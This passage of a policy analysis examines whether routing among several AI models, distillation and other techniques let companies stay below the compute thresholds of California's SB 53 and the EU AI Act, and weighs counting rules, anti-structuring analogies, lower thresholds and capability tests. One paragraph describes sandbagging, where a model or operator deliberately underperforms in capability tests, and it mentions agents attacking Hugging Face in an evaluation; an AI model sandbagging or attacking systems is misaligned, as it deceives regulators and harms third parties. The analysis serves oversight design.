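Routing doesn't help the company in the EU. Each of its three models is above 10^25 FLOP, so the AI Act presumes that all three have systemic risk, and the company must evaluate and protect three models instead of one. To divide 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP among models that each stay within the EU threshold, it would need at least twelve models, and the Commission could still designate any of them. A company that sells in both markets would therefore have to do most of the safety work for the EU anyway, and by escaping SB 53 it would avoid only the requirements specific to California.

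Now suppose the company has also trained a separate model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. According to the National Law Review's summary, SB 53 applies to anyone who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model, so the company is a frontier developer. The definition has no time limit, so deleting the large model would apparently not change the company's status. With more than $500 million in revenue, the company must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

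Even then, the three-model chatbot would remain largely outside the law. The company could leave the smaller models out of its framework and release them without a transparency report. If it added the large model to the router's pool, it would need a report only for that model.

If the company and its affiliates earned less than $500 million in the previous year, the large model would still make it a frontier developer, but with fewer duties. It would have to report critical safety incidents and publish what the California Assembly's analysis of the bill calls a "high-level transparency report". It would not need a framework, and the attorney general could not seek the law's civil penalties. Without the large model, the company's revenue would not matter, because SB 53's revenue test applies only to companies that have crossed the compute threshold. The EU's presumption of systemic risk does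 not depend on revenue.

A third party that owned the router and accessed the three models through their developers' APIs would have no duties under SB 53. It could add a model trained with 10^27 FLOP and still have none, so it would have no reason to use only small models. In the EU, the developers would keep their Article 55 duties, and the router's owner would have the duties of a system provider.

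In California, a company's status depends on what it has trained and depends little on how it arranges its models in a product. To avoid SB 53 altogether, a company must not train any model above 10^26 FLOP. How much it gives up by staying below that threshold depends on how good a model trained with less compute can be.

### Leading models below 10^26 FLOP

No known model had crossed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2024, while about 20 appeared to have crossed 10^25, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Early in 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model, that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note from Mollick quoted on Willison's blog. It was reasonable to expect most leading models to exceed California's threshold by 2026.

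On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's policy on scaling AI safely, wrote that outsiders had overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, and some with considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. They included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

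McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, according to a forum post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. SB 53 counts that training too, so a figure for pretraining alone would not have shown that the models stayed under the threshold.

Since he wrote "most", some Claude models may well be above the threshold. In a reply to backslashN, the forum commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are above it, that Opus 5.5 probably is too, and that Opus 4.5 through 4.8 are probably below it. One model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer.

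If Nesov is right, Fable 5 is an example of a product with components on both sides of the threshold. When its classifiers detect a risky request and Opus 4.8 answers instead, the request moves from a frontier model to one that SB 53 does not cover. Anthropic would need a transparency report for Fable but not for Opus. But the switch is a safeguard and does not change the training compute of either model.

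Nesov's numbers are personal guesses, and his revisions show how uncertain such estimates are. He had estimated that training an early Opus 4 model took about 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming that Anthropic used the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips and 8-bit numbers. After the disclosure, he thought 25,000 chips and 16-bit numbers more likely. These chips perform about half as many 16-bit operations per second as 8-bit ones. For a run of the same length, the two changes therefore cut the estimate to a quarter, or about 7.5 × 10^25, which moves the model from well above California's threshold to below it.

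Company spending is an even poorer guide to the compute used to train a single model. Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. AI companies also need computing power to run experiments and answer users, so the total does not show how much went into any one training run.

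It does suggest that Anthropic could easily afford to cross the threshold. A chip with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 69 million hours to perform 10^26 operations. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of what Anthropic spent in the quarter. A lack of money is unlikely to explain why most of its models stayed below the threshold.

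Chinese developers had produced strong models below the threshold even earlier. When SB 53 became law in 2025, it would not have covered DeepSeek's latest models, according to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. Carnegie notes that US government testers had found those models far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warned that more efficient training could bring more capable and riskier models below 10^26 FLOP, as McCandlish now reports has happened.

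These cases make it easy to keep every component below the threshold. They also give a company less reason to use a router, because it can stay below the threshold with a single model that is already among the best available.

McCandlish argues that a rule based only on 10^26 FLOP can miss capable models, and that reliance on this threshold left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The second claim is harder to establish because SB 53's narrow list of reportable harms excluded most of what happened, however much compute OpenAI had used. McCandlish also acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training data. If OpenAI's models were below 10^26 FLOP, both the threshold and the list of harms would have excluded the incident from SB 53.

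Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, according to IT之家. Under that threshold, all three models in the example would be frontier models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. This is some evidence that Anthropic is not trying to keep its models from being covered by the law, although it already publishes safety documents for them and would have less extra work than a company starting from nothing.

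### Whether the product can match a larger model

A pure router cannot make the three-model product better at any task than the best of the three models at that task. If the models differed only in training compute, the one trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would usually be the strongest, and the router would add almost nothing. The router would be more useful if the company trained one model mainly for coding, another for biology and the third for general conversation. But in most tests of large models, even perfect routing has added only a few points to the best model's score.

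A router would be decisive for a company trying to avoid a threshold only in a narrow range of cases, where its best model falls just short of rivals above 10^26 FLOP and its other models happen to be good at the things the best one does badly. If the best model already matches those rivals because its training methods are better, the company can sell that model alone. If the best model is far behind, a router will not make up the difference.

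The company would gain more by having the models work together. We can roughly estimate the extra computation this would take from the rule of thumb that ten times more inference compute is worth about five times more pretraining. A model trained with all 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would have 2.4 times the training compute of the largest of the three, so the product would need about 3.5 times as much inference compute per question to make up the difference. If the company also had to stay below the EU's threshold, its best model would have at most 10^25 FLOP, a twelfth of the total, and the product would need about 35 times as much inference compute per question.

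These figures are rough because the benefit of extra inference varies greatly between tasks. More importantly, the company could get much of the same benefit by having one model reason for longer or try the problem several times. The other two models help only if they can do things that the first cannot, or if the company trains an orchestrator to use them well. Trained combinations of small models have sometimes beaten their best member by a wide margin. They support a stronger version of the avoidance argument than routers do, because a combination may have abilities that no test of the individual models would reveal.

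### Other ways to stay below

Training the three models in the example would take a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and cost about $170 million at the price assumed above, the same as training one large model. The company would also have to build the router, maintain three sets of weights and keep enough chips ready to run each of them.

A company that finds a better training method, by contrast, can use less compute and sell a simpler product. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress in AI to better algorithms rather than more compute. He also expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithms research, even if training runs do not get much larger.

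Data from OpenAI also suggest that progress has sped up. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on the company's own code. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

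More compute also lowers the loss, so this acceleration does not prove that OpenAI's training became more efficient. The loss also leaves out part of what makes a model useful. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. McCandlish's disclosure is better evidence on the threshold because it concerns training compute directly and includes that stage.

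Nesov guesses that methods new in 2026 make pretraining compute about three times as effective. He also supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If both guesses are right, Anthropic could now train an equally good model with about 10^26 FLOP, which is California's threshold. Another modest improvement would bring the model below the threshold without a router.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, by the researchers Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos, examines four techniques that could let a developer avoid a threshold while keeping or improving a model's abilities. They wrote before SB 53 existed and mostly analysed the EU AI Act and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Since then, SB 53 and the European Commission's guidelines have answered some of their questions:

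| Technique | Estimated effect | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training | Counts it | Counts it |
| Reusing a trained model, including distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Appears not to count the older model's compute | Counts the making of non-public training data, but not the older model's own training |
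| Model expansion | 20–76% less training compute | Probably counts both stages | Probably counts both stages |
| Extra inference | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Does not count it | Does not count it |

Fine-tuning was a loophole mainly under the executive order, which did not make clear whether fine-tuning compute counted toward the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos imagined a developer with a model just below the threshold. Training a better model from scratch would put the developer over, but it might be able to stay outside the rules by heavily fine-tuning the existing model instead. SB 53 and the Commission's guidelines would both add the fine-tuning compute to the original total. A gap remains for a company that fine-tunes someone else's model without using enough compute to take on duties of its own.

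In model expansion, a developer trains a small model, adds parameters to it and continues training, which usually takes less compute than training the larger model from scratch. Suppose a model would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train from scratch. A saving of 20–76% would reduce that to between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, all below California's threshold. If the savings estimate leaves out the compute used to train the small model, the total under both laws would be somewhat higher, because they probably count that compute too.

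Reusing a trained model is a more promising way round a threshold. Methods include distillation; kickstarting, in which an older model guides a new one early in its training; and reincarnation, in which a developer builds on the results of earlier training instead of starting again. With the full tenfold reduction in training compute, a developer could match a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP using only 5 × 10^25. That gain is much larger than any measured from a pure router.

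But distillation requires an older model. If a company trains that model itself with more than 10^26 FLOP, it becomes a frontier developer, although the distilled model may still be outside SB 53. If it distills another company's model instead, it can avoid that status, but the other company may try to stop it. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, check requests to Fable 5 for distillation attempts. Open-weight models are easier to distill because anyone can run them privately, though the best ones are some months behind the leading closed models.

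Distillation may already be helping companies keep their training compute down. Nesov raises the possibility that Anthropic partly distilled Opus 4.8 from the larger model behind Mythos 5. If so, some of Opus's ability comes from a training run that isn't included in its own compute count, and a company could deliberately do the same to keep a strong model below a threshold.

Extra inference is the simplest method, since a developer can use it without training anything new and neither law counts it. But the company pays for it every time someone uses the product, while training costs the same however many users there are. A company with a few customers who pay well for solutions to hard problems could accept that expense, but one running a free chatbot for hundreds of millions of users probably could not.

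The four techniques do not include combining models. Pistillo and Villalobos also list scaffolding, compression and solution choice as ways to improve a trained model, and say these need more research. Solution choice, in which a system produces several answers and picks the best, is close to orchestration, as are scaffolds that split a task among models. Neither list includes the basic function of a router, which is choosing which model gets a question.

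### How much a company would save by avoiding the rules

A company's incentive to avoid a law also depends on the cost of compliance. SB 53's publishing and reporting duties cost little compared with a training run of more than $100 million, so a company would be unwise to accept a worse product just to escape them. It might care more about the publicity that follows an incident report, or the risk of penalties for breaking promises in its own framework. If California made independent testing compulsory, as the state's November report recommends, companies would have more reason to avoid the law.

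The incentive to stay under the threshold is already stronger in the EU, where the duties and fines are heavier, but the threshold there is also ten times lower. A company would have to build its product from much weaker models, so the product would be less likely to compete with the best.

Routing is cheapest for a company that downloads open-weight models, because it does not pay to train them. But that company also has the least to avoid, because duties based on training compute apply to whoever trained the models.

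OpenAI and Anthropic have said they use routing to match effort to the question and to block risky requests, and neither reason has to do with a compute threshold. OpenAI also later moved towards a single model for both quick answers and long reasoning, whereas a company trying to avoid regulation by splitting up its compute would do the opposite.

Stated reasons are weak evidence, since a company trying to avoid a rule would be unlikely to say so. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret to protect their competitive position, and McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's disclosure would have a downside. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company keeps its models small to avoid a threshold or because small models are cheaper to run. The legal result is the same either way, because SB 53's compute count does not depend on why a developer stopped at 9 × 10^25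 FLOP.

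## Counting rules and other triggers that would close the gap

Lawmakers have four main ways to bring routed products under a frontier AI law. They could add up the training compute of all the component models, ban splitting up training to avoid the law, lower the compute threshold, or test what the product can do. Adding up compute works badly for routers because it treats many weak models as one strong one. A lower threshold would cover most of the strong component models, but only testing the product can find abilities that the models have only in combination.

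### Two ways to add up training compute

Aggregate compute is the training compute of a product's component models added together. The plain sum adds each model's full total:

plain sum = Σₘ Cₘ

Here Cₘ is all the compute behind model m, including the base model that its developer started from. The distinct sum counts each training run only once, however many components came from it:

distinct sum = Σᵣ cᵣ

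Here r runs over the separate training runs behind the product, and cᵣ is the compute used in run r alone.

Suppose a developer pretrains a base model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and makes two copies. It uses another 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train one copy to reason and another 1 × 10^25 to train the other to answer quickly. The finished models total 8 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. Their plain sum is 1.5 × 10^26, which is above California's threshold, but it counts the pretraining twice. The developer used only 9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold.

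The error grows with the number of versions. Suppose a company makes forty versions of a model that took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and uses another 3 × 10^22 FLOP on each. The plain sum, which counts the original model's training forty times, is about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The distinct sum, which counts it once, is 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below even the EU's threshold.

The distinct sum is fairer, but calculating it requires a compute figure for each training run and a record of which models were built from which. A developer has this information for its own models. The three models in the earlier example were trained separately, so both sums are 1.2 × 10^26 and either rule would cover that product in California.

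Neither sum measures what a product can do. Suppose a company routes among forty small models, each trained separately with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Both sums come to 1.2 × 10^26, so the law would treat the product like a frontier model. But a pure router cannot complete a task that all forty models fail, and each model was trained with less than a third of the EU's threshold compute. A single model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would probably be far more capable, yet the law would not cover it.

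Adding up compute could also discourage safeguards. If the developer of that larger model added a separately trained fallback of 2 × 10^25 FLOP to answer risky requests, the total would rise to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and the developer would take on new duties because it had made the product safer.

A narrower rule would add up only the models that can work on the same request:

count = maxₓ Σ cᵣ, over the training runs r behind the models that contribute to the answer to request x

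A pure router uses only one model for each answer, so the count is the compute of the largest model. The forty small models would count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP behind a router and 1.2 × 10^26 if all of them worked together. This rule fits the difference between routing and orchestration much better. It still exaggerates what most teams can do, since Kim and colleagues found in controlled tests that teams were on average no better than a single agent. Regulators could reasonably use the count to decide which products need a test, but it is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

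### Seven accounting principles

Any compute rule also needs to settle what counts as training. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose seven principles. They did not write them for routed products, but most have a clear effect if a law applies them to one:

| Principle | Effect on a routed product |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on development, including teacher models and discarded versions | A small distilled component brings its teacher's training into the count |
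| Exclude open models and data that the developer got free from others | Other people's open-weight models count as zero |
| Exclude work done only to reduce risks to society | Training a classifier that blocks dangerous requests does not count |
| Allow reasonable estimates | An operator can estimate figures that its suppliers keep secret |
| Require itemised reports that an auditor can check | The regulator can see which training runs are behind each component |
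| Set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough | A product can cross the cost threshold even if its compute is unclear |
| Update the thresholds and standards regularly | The rule can follow improvements in training methods |

The first principle would close the distillation gap. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that reportedly cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model whose outputs helped to train V3. They also criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for leaving out discarded versions and repeated computations.

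New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that clause, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). In the EU, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, interprets the Commission's guidelines as adding the original model's compute to a distilled model's total. A narrower rule would add only the compute used to generate the training data. A new law should specify which rule it uses, because the results can differ more than tenfold.

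The principles from Casper and colleagues don't determine whether the count in the shared-base example is 1.5 × 10^26 or 9 × 10^25. They define an AI system as one or more models combined with other software, and their definition of development includes building scaffolds, but their count is for developing a model. Casper and colleagues note that two models can differ by only a little fine-tuning, suggest that policymakers may want to regulate developers or "model families" instead, and leave the details to others. However, the first principle refers to a "project", so a law could reach the distinct sum by defining the whole product as one project.

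The exemption for open resources would defeat an aggregate rule where existing laws leave the largest gap. If a company downloads forty open-weight models and has them work together, its count is close to zero. Casper and colleagues defend the exemption because figures for open models are hard to find and anyone can already use the models. The second reason applies to each model alone, but not to a combination that took skill to build and can do things that none of the downloaded models can. The only open resources they would count are those the same developer released in roughly the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and leave it out of the count.

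### When the operator cannot see the figures

Under the fourth principle, a company that buys access to other developers' models could estimate their training compute from public information and the market price of compute. But such estimates can be far off. Nesov, for example, revised an estimate for an early Opus 4 model by a factor of four. If the company estimates 4 × 10^25 FLOP for each of three models, and each estimate could be off by a factor of four in either direction, the total could be anywhere from 3 × 10^25 to 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

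An outside operator would struggle to meet the EU's 30% margin of error for a closed model. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) describes two methods, tracking the chips and inspecting the architecture, and an outside operator can rarely use either.

A separate cost threshold doesn't help much. Casper and colleagues point out that when a developer buys queries from another company, the price is clear even if the compute is not. But an operator's bill depends on how much its customers use the model. Two operators could pay $1,000 and $10 million for access to the same model, and neither bill would show how much compute was used to train the model.

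The law could instead assume a compute figure. When a company modifies a model with systemic risk without knowing its original compute, the EU bases the one-third test on 10^25 FLOP, as Freshfields explains. If a rule for routers assumed 10^25 FLOP for every closed model, any product with more than ten of them would cross California's threshold. That would include a travel company's chatbot that uses closed models from eleven suppliers in case some of them fail.

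It would be better for the regulator to add up the training compute. Developers would confidentially give it their compute figures and records of which models were derived from which, and an operator would submit only a list of the models in its product. The regulator would have to answer quickly, because an operator can change those models overnight. The regulator could also publish a broad range for each model, such as 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, which would reveal something about the developer's methods but much less than the exact figure.

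### Rules against splitting

A company might still arrange its models in a way the counting rule doesn't anticipate. Other areas of law deal with similar problems by looking at a person's purpose or at who controls whom.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, so someone who wants to avoid a report might divide $19,800 into two deposits of $9,900. Two rules apply. The first is a federal regulation, the eCFR's *Aggregation*, which requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in a business day. The person's motive is irrelevant. In an example from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office, a bank must report $11,000 when someone puts $5,000 into a personal account and $6,000 into an employer's account on the same day.

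The bank must also decide whether related companies are really separate. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012) presumes that separately incorporated companies are independent, even if they have the same owner. Evidence such as shared staff, a shared address or mixed funds can rebut that presumption. If the bank concludes that two companies are not independent, it should add together their deposits from the same day, such as $6,000 from one and $5,000 from the other.

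The second rule, in the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, bans "structuring", which means arranging a transaction, or helping to arrange one, to evade the report. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The ban covers deposits that the first rule misses. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) explains that banks do not add up $9,900 deposits made on different days, but that a customer who spreads them out to avoid a report has still broken the law.

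Purpose is hard to prove. According to the Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*, since 1994 prosecutors have had to prove only that the person meant to evade the report, not that they acted wilfully. Even so, the pattern of deposits may not be enough. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the US bank regulators' manual, warns examiners not to assume structuring when a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should look at the account's history first.

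An AI company's intent to avoid the law would be much harder to prove than a bank customer's. Few people have a good reason to split cash into deposits just below the reporting limit, but AI companies have obvious reasons to train several models, since small ones are cheaper and faster to run. A regulator would probably need internal messages or a whistleblower to prove intent. Itemised accounts would help by showing when the company changed its training plans.

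A purpose clause could also cover too much. FFIEC quotes a definition of structuring that includes "one or more transactions in currency in any amount". With equally broad wording, an AI law would forbid a company from stopping at 9 × 10^25 FLOP to stay below 10^26. But compute thresholds normally leave companies free to train smaller models, and some of those models will be safer. So the clause would have to target companies that split up their training but still sell a product with the abilities of a covered model. To apply it, the regulator would need to test the product, and if the test found dangerous abilities, the company's purpose would hardly matter.

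Air pollution law looks at control instead of purpose. When issuing permits, US regulators treat several facilities as a single source if they belong to the same industrial group, stand on contiguous or adjacent land and are under common control. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2018) applied the common control test to Meadowbrook, a company that planned to turn landfill gas into natural gas. Another company owned the landfill and would pipe the gas to Meadowbrook. The agency had sometimes found common control where one business depended heavily on another. In this case, it narrowed the test to whether one company has the power to dictate decisions that affect the other's pollution duties, and agreed that Pennsylvania could treat the two as separate sources.

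By that test, a router's operator and its suppliers are separate too. The operator cannot tell the suppliers how to train their models, even if its product would stop working without those models. Meadowbrook also argued that the landfill's managers could not certify that a plant complied when they had no right to inspect its equipment. An operator would have the same problem if a law made it certify a supplier's closed model.

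A common-control rule would mainly catch a parent company that trained its models through several subsidiaries. SB 53, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, adds up the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but not their compute. The U.S. House of Representatives' federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), likewise counts affiliates only in its tests of revenue and spending. Lawmakers could easily extend either text to compute. But the change would do little unless the law also added up compute across models, because a single company can already train three models below the threshold without becoming a frontier developer.

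Both analogies also depend on quantities that add up. Two deposits of $6,000 make $12,000 in cash, and two chimneys that each emit 60 tonnes of a pollutant emit 120 tonnes in total. But two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each are not equivalent to one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The case for adding their training compute is therefore weaker than the case for adding deposits or emissions, unless a test shows that the combination is more capable than either model alone.

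### A lower threshold for each model

Lowering the threshold avoids most of these problems, because each developer measures only its own models. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes covering developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

If the developer is large enough, this rule covers all three models in the earlier example and both models in the shared-base example. It also covers the strong models behind most third-party routers, because it applies to the companies that trained them. It does not cover forty models trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP each, or a company that only runs a router.

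The framework also has some duties that go beyond single models. Every six months, a developer would publish a report on the risks from all the models it offers to the public and any much riskier ones it uses internally. That report would be a natural place to assess how the models work together. A developer would also have to publish a new safety document if it publicly released a covered model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier covered model of similar or greater ability. Removing a router that sends risky requests to a weaker model could therefore require new disclosures, even if the developer retrained nothing.

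The revenue and spending tests in the June framework address much of the objection that a lower threshold covers too many companies. The technology investor David Sacks raised this objection in October, arguing that a draft bill by Anthropic with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). At the chip price assumed earlier, that much compute costs only about $14 million, but a start-up that trained a model for this amount would have no duties under the framework until it became a large company.

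The number of covered models could still grow quickly. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold of 10^25 would cover more. McCandlish's disclosure in December suggests that outsiders can overestimate training compute, so these projections may be too high. But the disclosure also means that many leading models are below 10^26, which is a reason to want the lower threshold.

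Better training methods will weaken any fixed threshold. If they tripled the value of each unit of compute every year, a tenfold cut in the threshold would make up for about two years of progress. A regulator should therefore be able to lower the threshold again. Under the FRONTIER Act, the responsible official could only raise it. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency and to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But more efficient algorithms reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, so this evidence would most often support lowering the threshold, which the official could not do.

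A lower threshold doesn't guarantee a stronger law either. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves. The Commerce Department would have to go to court to block a dangerous model, and it couldn't set standards for what counts as safe. Anthropic has since promised to revise the part that overrides state laws.

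### Testing what the product can do

A capability trigger applies when a model or product reaches a set level in tests, whatever its training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), compares the options. Training compute is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk, so a definition based on compute can easily drift from its purpose. Testing ability directly removes one proxy. A definition based on risk would remove both, but risk is even harder to measure than ability.

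A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and also any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024. The second test would have covered models that gained their abilities from better training methods. Lawmakers later replaced that test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. LawAI's paper points out that the replacement narrowed the bill's coverage, whereas the original test had widened it, because a model could meet either test under the draft but had to meet both under the final bill.

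The draft still compared single models, so it would not have covered a combination of weaker ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, argues that identical abilities should not lead to different duties just because one developer used less compute. It wants Congress to tell the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to develop and update a definition based on abilities that matter for catastrophic risk. That definition would not cover a combination of weaker models either, unless its drafters extended it to products.

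The think tank also wants the category to stay small, which could conflict with its focus on risk. If "frontier" means the few most capable current models, a model leaves the category when stronger ones appear, even though it is still just as able to help someone make a weapon. A fixed level of dangerous ability makes more sense for catastrophic risk because it would keep that model covered, though the category would grow as more models reached that level. Regulators could drop an ability from the list once it was so widely available that controlling one more product would make no difference.

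If a product only routes each request to one model, the model suppliers may already have test results that show the upper limit of the product's abilities, so the operator mainly needs to measure how often it refuses harmful requests. If the models work together, someone has to test the whole product on the dangerous tasks, with the same tools, number of agents and inference compute that customers can get.

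Testing costs money, especially when successes are rare. If a product succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts, testers need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). A product with forty models has 780 possible pairs, so nobody could test every combination this thoroughly. Testers would have to concentrate on the combinations that the orchestrator uses and start with a short screening test. Most products would fail it, and those that succeeded would get the full set of tests.

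Sandbagging is a second problem. A model sandbags if it deliberately does worse in a test than it could, and a company can do something similar by submitting a weakened product. Routers make this easy, because an operator could raise the weight on cost during the test, so that the small model answered the hard questions, and lower it again afterwards. Testers can make this harder by using ordinary customer accounts and checking the logs of which model answered. They can also compare the product's score with its components' scores. A low score would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove cheating, since OpenRouter's automatic option scored far below GPT-5 even though GPT-5 was in its pool. If a component hides an ability in every test, testers will not be able to tell from the product's score.

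Because of the third objection, a capability trigger cannot fully replace a compute threshold. LawAI's paper notes that a developer can estimate a model's training compute in advance, but usually no one can measure the model's abilities until after training. A law that relied only on product tests would impose no duties during training or before release. It would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. LawAI therefore recommended that California use compute as the first filter and capability tests as a complement.

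Whoever sets the test must also be able to change it. US limits on supercomputer exports in the 1990s used a measure of processing speed that kept going out of date, and LawAI's paper reports that the controls were ineffective for several years after the measure became obsolete. Federal agencies can take several months to several years to change a rule. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would need to state plainly that the agency may define and update the test.

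### A combined clause

The best parts of these proposals fit together in five rules:

1. A large developer has duties for each of its models above 10^25 FLOP from the start of training. The count includes the training of any closed model that it used as a teacher.
2. A company that routes requests to such a model must measure how often the whole product refuses harmful requests, and measure again after a major change to the router or the pool.
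3. A company must screen its product for dangerous abilities if several models, or several copies of one, can work on the same request, and either one of them is above 10^25 FLOP or their distinct sum is above 10^26. Open-weight models count. The regulator can order the same test for any other product if it has evidence of danger.
4. If the full tests confirm a dangerous ability, the operator must add safeguards and report incidents, whatever the product's compute.
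5. Companies under common control count as one, and nobody may give testers a different product from the one that customers get.

The clause gives different results from a simple sum or a lower threshold for several kinds of product. The table assumes that the developers are large companies and that the models have separate training runs except where they share a base:

| Product | Distinct sum above 10^26 | Models above 10^25 | Combined clause |
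|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's router over models of 3, 4 and 5 × 10^25 | Covers it | Covers all three models | Duties for all three, and a refusal test |
| A router over two versions of one base, 9 × 10^25 in total | Misses it | Covers both models | Duties for both, and a refusal test |
| A third party's router over closed frontier models | Depends on secret figures | Covers the suppliers only | Suppliers keep their duties; the operator tests refusals |
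| A router over forty open models of 3 × 10^24 | Covers it, though every component is weak | Covers nobody | No duties unless the regulator orders a test |
| The same forty models working as a team | Covers it | Covers nobody | The operator screens the product |
| A model of 9 × 10^25 with a safety fallback of 2 × 10^25 | Covers it because of the fallback | Covers both models | Duties for both, and a refusal test that shows whether the fallback works |

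The third rule is the most expensive, because thousands of companies build agents on leading models and many of them run several copies at once. The law could let these companies rely on the developer's tests if they use no more agents, tools or inference compute than the developer used in testing. It could also exempt small companies, though some of the best orchestration might come from them.

The line between routing and joint work will sometimes be unclear. Sakana's Fugu does both, and a cascade may or may not pass one model's failed answer to the next. The operator's logs would settle most cases, since they record which models handled a request and what each one received.

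No rule about products would cover a person who combines two companies' models without an operator in between, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Only the developers could look for that danger in advance, by testing their models in combination with competitors' models.

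## The model or the deployed system: the arguments

Only a rule about models can protect weights from theft or apply before a company has anything to sell. But the router, the filters and the users are outside the model, and they largely determine whether a dangerous ability harms anyone. Frontier AI law therefore needs duties for both models and deployed systems. South Korea and China already regulate AI systems or services, though neither country has a rule that clearly deals with routers.

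### The case for regulating the model

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the best available way to identify the general-purpose models that need a regulator's attention. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from LawAI, reaches much the same conclusion. Heim and Koessler count calls to other models as part of the system, not the model, so their threshold would not account for a router.

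Supporters of regulating models argue that training creates dangerous abilities. More training compute makes a model better at predicting text, and better prediction usually comes with a wider range of abilities. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly. According to LawAI's article, early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. Critics say that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, not from a sudden change in the model. But all-or-nothing scoring is often right for dangerous tasks, since a cyberattack that almost works does no damage. If models can start succeeding at these tasks without warning, someone has to examine each large model once it exists.

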